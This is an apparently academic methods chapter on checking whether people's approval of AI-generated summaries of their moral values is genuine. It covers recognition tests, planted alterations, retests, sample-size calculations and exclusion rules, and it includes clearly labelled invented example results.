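A moral summary can work in the same way. Nearly everyone would accept "You weigh loyalty to the person who confided in you against the harm that silence could do", so a system that wrote this for every user would have a very high approval rate. In the moral-graph study, 95% of people felt that a merged card represented them well, and the Forer effect may partly explain this. If Anna can't tell her summary from three others, her approval of it is weak evidence that it captures what distinguishes her.

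Someone who guesses picks the right summary out of four 25% of the time. Among 100 people who all guessed, we would expect 25 correct choices, and 34 or more would occur only about 3% of the time. If a share k of people recognise their summary and the rest guess, the share of correct choices is:

c = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (c − 0.25)/0.75

If 70 people out of 100 choose correctly, k = 0.60, meaning that about 60 recognised their summary and 10 of the other 40 guessed correctly. This calculation is only right if everyone either recognises their summary or guesses at random among the four options. Someone who can rule out two of the four has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, so some of the apparent recognition may be partial knowledge.

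We can learn very little about Anna herself from one choice. If she guessed on eight topics, she would have only a 2.7% chance of getting five or more right.

Personality research suggests that the task can be hard. Norman Sundberg found in 1955 that students could not reliably tell a genuine interpretation of their test results from a fake one made of generalities. In a test of astrology that Shawn Carlson published in 1985, volunteers did no better than chance at picking out their own results on a standard personality questionnaire from among other people's. Anna's task should be easier because she has just judged cases on the subject of the summary. Participants in the study by Yun and colleagues rated unlabelled answers based on their own chats far above answers designed to be the opposite, but opposites are easier to reject than the views of three ordinary strangers.

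A serious weakness of this method is that choosing the right summary shows only that it fits better than the others on offer. If the other three say that one must never reveal a secret, that one may always do so, and that it depends on who asks, Anna will recognise hers at once, even though it leaves out the deceived friends. The researcher can therefore replace one of the three with a close rival, such as Anna's own summary with an exception for telling a friend about a spouse's deception, and ask which of the four comes closest to her view. If she prefers the rival, she has exposed the omission without anybody telling her anything false. Sets that include a close rival need separate analysis, because a participant who chooses the rival is correcting her summary, not failing to recognise it.

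### Restating the position first, or having to edit it

The researcher can also ask Anna to write down her own principle before she sees the model's. A judge who doesn't know her verdicts, or which text is hers, then works out what the two principles imply for the same cases. If Anna wrote "to prevent harm, or if a friend is being made a fool of", the comparison reveals the exception missing from the model's summary, even if she later approves it.

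The French experiment gives indirect support, since students detected far more swaps when they recalled a choice in detail before seeing its supposed outcome. But those interviews lasted up to 45 minutes, and recalling a particular choice is different from formulating a rule. People can be bad at formulating rules, like the participant who wrote one for email addresses and then broke it. A discrepancy between Anna's text and the model's may therefore mean that she described her view poorly and the model described it better. Writing a rule also commits her to it, so she may resist a summary she would otherwise have accepted for good reasons. Testing both texts on held-out cases can help show which is closer to her view.

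To prevent a reflexive "yes", Anna can be required to change something in the summary, or name a case where it would give the wrong answer, before she approves it. The choice blindness experiments made corrections optional, so they give no direct evidence about required edits. A study that requires an edit should randomly assign who has to make one.

People who are required to edit the summary may make a trivial change, such as replacing "only" with "solely". If the summary is already right, a forced edit can't improve it and may make it worse. Editing may also make people more satisfied without making the text more accurate. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2018 that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The researcher should therefore judge the edits by whether the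 new text predicts held-out verdicts better than the old one, not by how people feel about it. The system must also apply the edit, which the moral-graph chatbot failed to do for the participant who kept adding "only with fellow Christians".

### What open and hidden checks measure

People can be much better at finding an error when they are looking for one, as in an open check, than at noticing it unprompted, as in a hidden check. Marchant and colleagues recall that the researchers who first swapped photographs of faces had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if asked to detect them. In Vogel's online experiment with faces, people missed 24% of swaps when they were told to catch them and 58% when they were not.

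Suppose that 10% of summaries are wrong, that people object to 3% of the right ones, and that errors in summaries are as noticeable as those swapped faces. Then 2.7% of endorsed summaries would be wrong at the warned hit rate of 0.76, and 6.2% at the unwarned rate of 0.42. A researcher who measured the hit rate in warned people and applied it to unwarned people would underestimate the errors among endorsed summaries by more than half.

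People who miss most errors in an open check, while searching for them, are unlikely to catch more when they aren't looking. But if they catch most of the errors, we still don't know how many they would have noticed without being told to look.

For a system in ordinary use, the unprompted rate is the one that matters, because users approve a summary while trying to do something else and have no more reason to expect a mistake than the students who never met the incompetent experimenter. But hidden alterations may be unacceptable in such a system. The users have not agreed to take part in an experiment, nobody will debrief them, and a false statement about their values could affect what the system does for them. The operator can instead measure the unprompted rate among consenting research participants who use the same interface, and use only open checks with everyone else.

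The operator could also make an open check a permanent part of the system, for example by having every user choose between two rival summaries. The check would then measure how users perform in ordinary use. Testing a permanent check would take more than one session, because people who see the same warning or choice every week may stop paying attention to it.

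## Combining the checks in one study

Each check can expose a fault that the others miss, so a study that relies on people's endorsements should ideally use all four. But some checks interfere with each other. The times below are for the design described later in this section and assume half a minute per case or statement.

| Safeguard | Detects | Misses | Participant time | Damage to other checks |
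|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-elicitation | Inconsistent verdicts | Mistakes people repeat | 8 min | May make people more alert |
| Planted alterations | Agreement with wrong statements | Faults in the real summary | 18 min, with debriefing | Can change views and arouse suspicion |
| Comparison with case verdicts | Summaries that predict badly | Reasons for a mismatch | 8 min for held-out cases | Little, if people don't see the mismatches |
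| Delayed retest | Endorsements that fade | Whether a lasting change is an improvement | 8 min and another session | None, if it comes last |

### Conflicts of order

A check can itself affect how participants answer later questions. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, make this point about checks on whether a treatment worked. They cite an experiment in which sorrow made people less satisfied with their lives, but not if they had first described their feelings. Of the 204 psychology articles they found with such a check, 180 used a verbal question and always put it at the same point, so readers couldn't tell whether it had affected later answers.

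Planted alterations can contaminate a retest. Leaving the altered cases out of the retest helps only if the alterations don't affect people's answers to the other cases. They may, since Hall and colleagues found that altering people's answers about policies shifted their voting intentions, although Rieznik and colleagues found no such shift.

Judging the cases twice may in turn make Anna quicker to notice an alteration, because she remembers her answers better or suspects a test of her consistency. The closest evidence is about trap questions, which contain a hidden instruction that only careful readers will follow. Hauser and Schwarz, in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, found that people reasoned more carefully on later tasks after answering such a question. However, Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure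 to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, found that the questions did not make people less susceptible to survey context.

The researcher can't run any more covert trials after disclosing the alterations. The researcher also has to wait until after the retest to ask Anna which of her verdicts she would withdraw, because that question shows her the earlier answers.

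Moving the alterations to the end of the last session would keep them from affecting the retest, but by then Anna would have judged some cases three times, and anyone who had dropped out would be missing. Randomly assigning people to different checks is better.

### A worked design

On day 1, everyone judges 20 cases about secrets and 20 about promises. For each topic, the software randomly selects 12 verdicts for a model to summarize and holds back the other eight. A week later, the software randomly assigns everyone who returns to a retest group or a catch-trial group, and randomly picks the topic whose summary they will see. Because people aren't assigned until then, dropouts during the first week can't make the groups differ.

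| Day | Retest group | Catch-trial group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 cases (20 min) | 40 cases (20 min) |
| 8 | 16 of these cases again, 8 per topic (8 min) | 16 new cases about lost property (8 min) |
| 8 | Summary of one topic (2 min) | Summary of one topic (2 min) |
| 8 | | 16 statements about the other topic, 4 of them altered (8 min) |
| 8 | | Questions about what they noticed, then debriefing (10 min) |
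| 29 | 16 cases not repeated on day 8, 8 per topic (8 min) | |
| 29 | List of day-1 verdicts to keep or withdraw (6 min) | |
| Total | 44 min | 48 min |

The cases about lost property ensure that both groups have done the same amount of work by the time they read their summaries. The software chooses the cases for day 29 before it chooses the topic.

Suppose Anna is in the catch-trial group and sees her summary about secrets. She then reads 16 statements about promises, with the same question and buttons. Twelve each report one verdict, and the other four are one-sentence rules that each cover two of the remaining cases. Two verdicts and two rules, at random positions, are altered so that each contradicts one of her answers. A rule about two cases is easier to check than a summary of 12, so people may catch fewer errors in real summaries.

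This group judges each case only once before the alterations, so if the response error (e) is 0.10, about 10% of the alterations will correct a slip. A true hit rate (h) of 50% and a false-alarm rate (f) of 3% would then give an observed hit rate of 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 3% = 45.3%. The observed rate can be corrected using an estimate of e from the retest group's repeated cases.

The comparison with held-out verdicts uses both groups, since everyone gave those verdicts before any feedback. In the retest group, the topic without a summary shows how much verdicts change without one. If this group objects to its real summaries more often than the catch-trial group does, being asked a second time has probably made people readier to object. This test takes fewer resources than the Solomon design but is less complete.

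Because the groups are separate, nobody takes both the catch trials and the retest. The study therefore can't show whether the people who miss alterations are also the ones whose endorsements weaken over time.

### How many people it takes

Suppose the researcher wants to estimate a hit rate near 50% to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. If every altered trial were independent, the number needed would be:

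1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384 trials

Four trials from the same person are not independent, so the sample has to be larger. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the multiplier for students taught in the same group as 1 + ρ(m − 1). Here, m is the number of altered trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's responses. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9, so the study needs about 730 trials, or 183 people.

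The correlation could be higher or lower than 0.3. In Strandberg and colleagues' first experiment on lasting attitude change, 45 people corrected neither of their two alterations, 56 corrected one and 39 corrected both, which implies a ρ of about 0.2. In Wu's study, 11 people made all 18 detections, which implies a value between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on how the detections were divided among them. Strandberg and colleagues' online study of American voters implies roughly 0.6.

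| Correlation (ρ) | Altered trials needed | People needed, with four trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 384 | 96 |
| 0.2 | 615 | 154 |
| 0.3 | 730 | 183 |
| 0.6 | 1,076 | 269 |

A small pilot can show which row is most realistic. With 183 people and ρ = 0.3, the margin would be about six points each for reversed verdicts and altered rules, and about seven points for the first alteration each person meets. Correcting for accidental hits widens each margin by about a tenth.

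To have 183 people in each group on day 8, the researcher would need to recruit about 416 if 12% miss each later session. Of the retest group, 161 would return on day 29, which is enough to measure movement towards the summary to within three or four points, provided that most changes in verdicts are random slips. Participants would spend about 280 hours on the study in total.

### Reading the results together

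The four sets of results below are invented. "Shift" is the increase in the share of verdicts that fit the summary, beyond any increase on the topic whose summary people did not see.

| Invented result | e | h | Held-out verdicts predicted from own summary | Predicted from another person's | Shift at retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful readers, poor summaries | 0.10 | 80% | 66% | 64% | 1 point |
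| Careless readers, stable verdicts | 0.10 | 15% | 82% | 64% | 0 points |
| Good summaries that influence people | 0.10 | 80% | 82% | 64% | 6 points |
| Inconsistent verdicts | 0.25 | 50% | 70% | 59% | 1 point |

If people notice most planted errors, their agreement probably isn't careless. But if their own summaries predict their verdicts hardly better than somebody else's do, the researcher shouldn't use those summaries to decide new cases. The summaries may be too vague, or their faults may be harder to spot than the planted ones. The researcher should next check the list of verdicts on day 29. If people keep the verdicts that conflict with their summaries, the model should rewrite the summaries, and the researcher should test the new versions on fresh cases. If people withdraw those verdicts, the principle may be their more considered view.

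When participants miss most planted alterations but judge the cases the same way at retest, their stable verdicts don't show that they meant their "yes" to the summary. With a hit rate of 15%, they would have approved most wrong summaries too. If 10% of summaries were wrong and f was 3%, the formula for wrong endorsements gives 8.9%, so asking for agreement would barely have reduced the share of wrong summaries. The researcher can still use the summaries because they predict verdicts well, but should call them accurate descriptions and not claim reflective endorsement. The next study should make people read more carefully, for instance by asking them to pick their own summary from several.

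**Good summaries that influence people.** The summaries matched most of people's earlier verdicts, and reading them moved people's later verdicts even closer to the summaries. The researcher can report both findings, but can't treat the later verdicts as independent confirmation of the summaries. A follow-up study could test whether people learned something by asking for their reasons and showing altered summaries on some topics.

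**Inconsistent verdicts.** A score of 70% with an e of 0.25 reflects the same accuracy as a score of 82% with an e of 0.10. The higher e lowers the ceiling for prediction from 90% to 75%. Removing the effect of slips gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.50 = 0.90, so the summaries match 90% of settled views in both cases. Improving the model would therefore bring little benefit. The researcher should first find out whether the cases are ambiguous or people feel torn about them.

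### A version for a small budget

A researcher can still learn a good deal from 100 people in one 20-minute session. Each person judges 28 cases about secrets (14 minutes). The researcher gives the model 20 of these judgments and holds back eight. Each person then judges eight of the earliest cases again (4 minutes). Finally, they pick their own summary from a set of four and say whether they endorse it (2 minutes). The other three summaries come from people in a pilot.

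This takes 33 hours of participants' time instead of 280, deceives nobody, and measures prediction accuracy to within about three points. But participants' memory of their earlier answers will make e too low and the ceiling too high.

If the budget doesn't stretch even to this, the comparison with held-out verdicts should be the last check to go, because it tests the summary directly. Each omission rules out a conclusion:

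- Without a retest, the researcher can't say that an endorsement lasts, or how far the feedback changed people's views.
- Without planted alterations, there is no estimate of how often people would have approved a wrong summary unprompted.
- Without blind re-elicitation, the researcher can't tell a summary's errors from people's slips.
- Without held-out verdicts, the study can show that people accept their summaries but not that the summaries predict what they would say about a new case.

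### Rules to fix in advance

Before recruiting anyone, the researcher should write down how serious a misstatement must be for a summary to count as wrong, what counts as an objection, which comparison answers the main question, and whose data to exclude. Exclusions need particular care because dropping careless participants can invalidate the result, even though it looks like good practice.

In Wu's study, excluding the 39 people who missed all four swaps would have raised the hit rate from 9% to 41%, since the other 11 caught 18 of their 44 swaps. Excluding people who become suspicious distorts the result in the other direction. *Self-delivered misinformation* left eight of its 54 participants out of its later analyses because they had detected the manipulation. That makes sense in a study of how false feedback affects people who believe it, but a study of endorsement would lose some of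 its most careful readers.

Exclusions can also bias a comparison between randomly assigned groups. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, asked about 1,200 Americans whether they would vote to keep a state judge in office. Half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The news lowered support by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who placed themselves close to the judge politically, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The news had made her look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were already more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading it.

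Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experiments in leading political science journals had selected participants or adjusted results using something measured after the treatment. A researcher who analyses the retest only for people who endorsed their summaries makes the same mistake.

Excluding people who fail a check can make groups differ even when they fail at similar rates. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, repeated a survey experiment on support for a nuclear strike with 2,733 people, who read different accounts of how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work. In two versions, 6.4% and 7.5% of people failed a question about what they had read. Women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one version and 63.7% in the other, so dropping them would have left the groups no longer alike.

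Excluding people who fail a check before random assignment does not create this bias, but the results then apply only to people who can pass the check. The benefit may be small. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, 2025) compared 66 experimental effects and found that keeping only people who passed raised the average effect from 0.05 to 0.06. Trap questions made no difference. The largest gain came from questions about the treatment itself, which are also the most likely to cause the bias that Aronow and colleagues describe.

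Matthew Blackwell and colleagues note that questions asked before a treatment can influence how people respond to it, and that some of these effects last for weeks. A plain comprehension question on day 1, a week before the summary, is therefore safer than a trap question just before the summary. A single question is also a poor measure of attention. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez cite a survey in which the correlation between passing one attention check and passing another was only 0.38 to 0.46.

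For the worked design, the exclusion rules could be:

1. Exclude people only for failures on day 1, such as misunderstanding what "may tell" means after a second explanation, and do so before assigning groups.
2. After that, analyse everyone in the group the software assigned them to, however fast, careless or suspicious they seem.
3. Discard a trial only if the software failed to display it properly. Whoever decides this should not know how the person responded.
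4. Record suspicion as a result, and report how many people left each group and when.

The researcher can still repeat the analysis without the people who answered fastest on day 1 to check whether careless people distort the findings. That comparison is fair because neither the summary nor the alterations could have affected how fast people answered that day.
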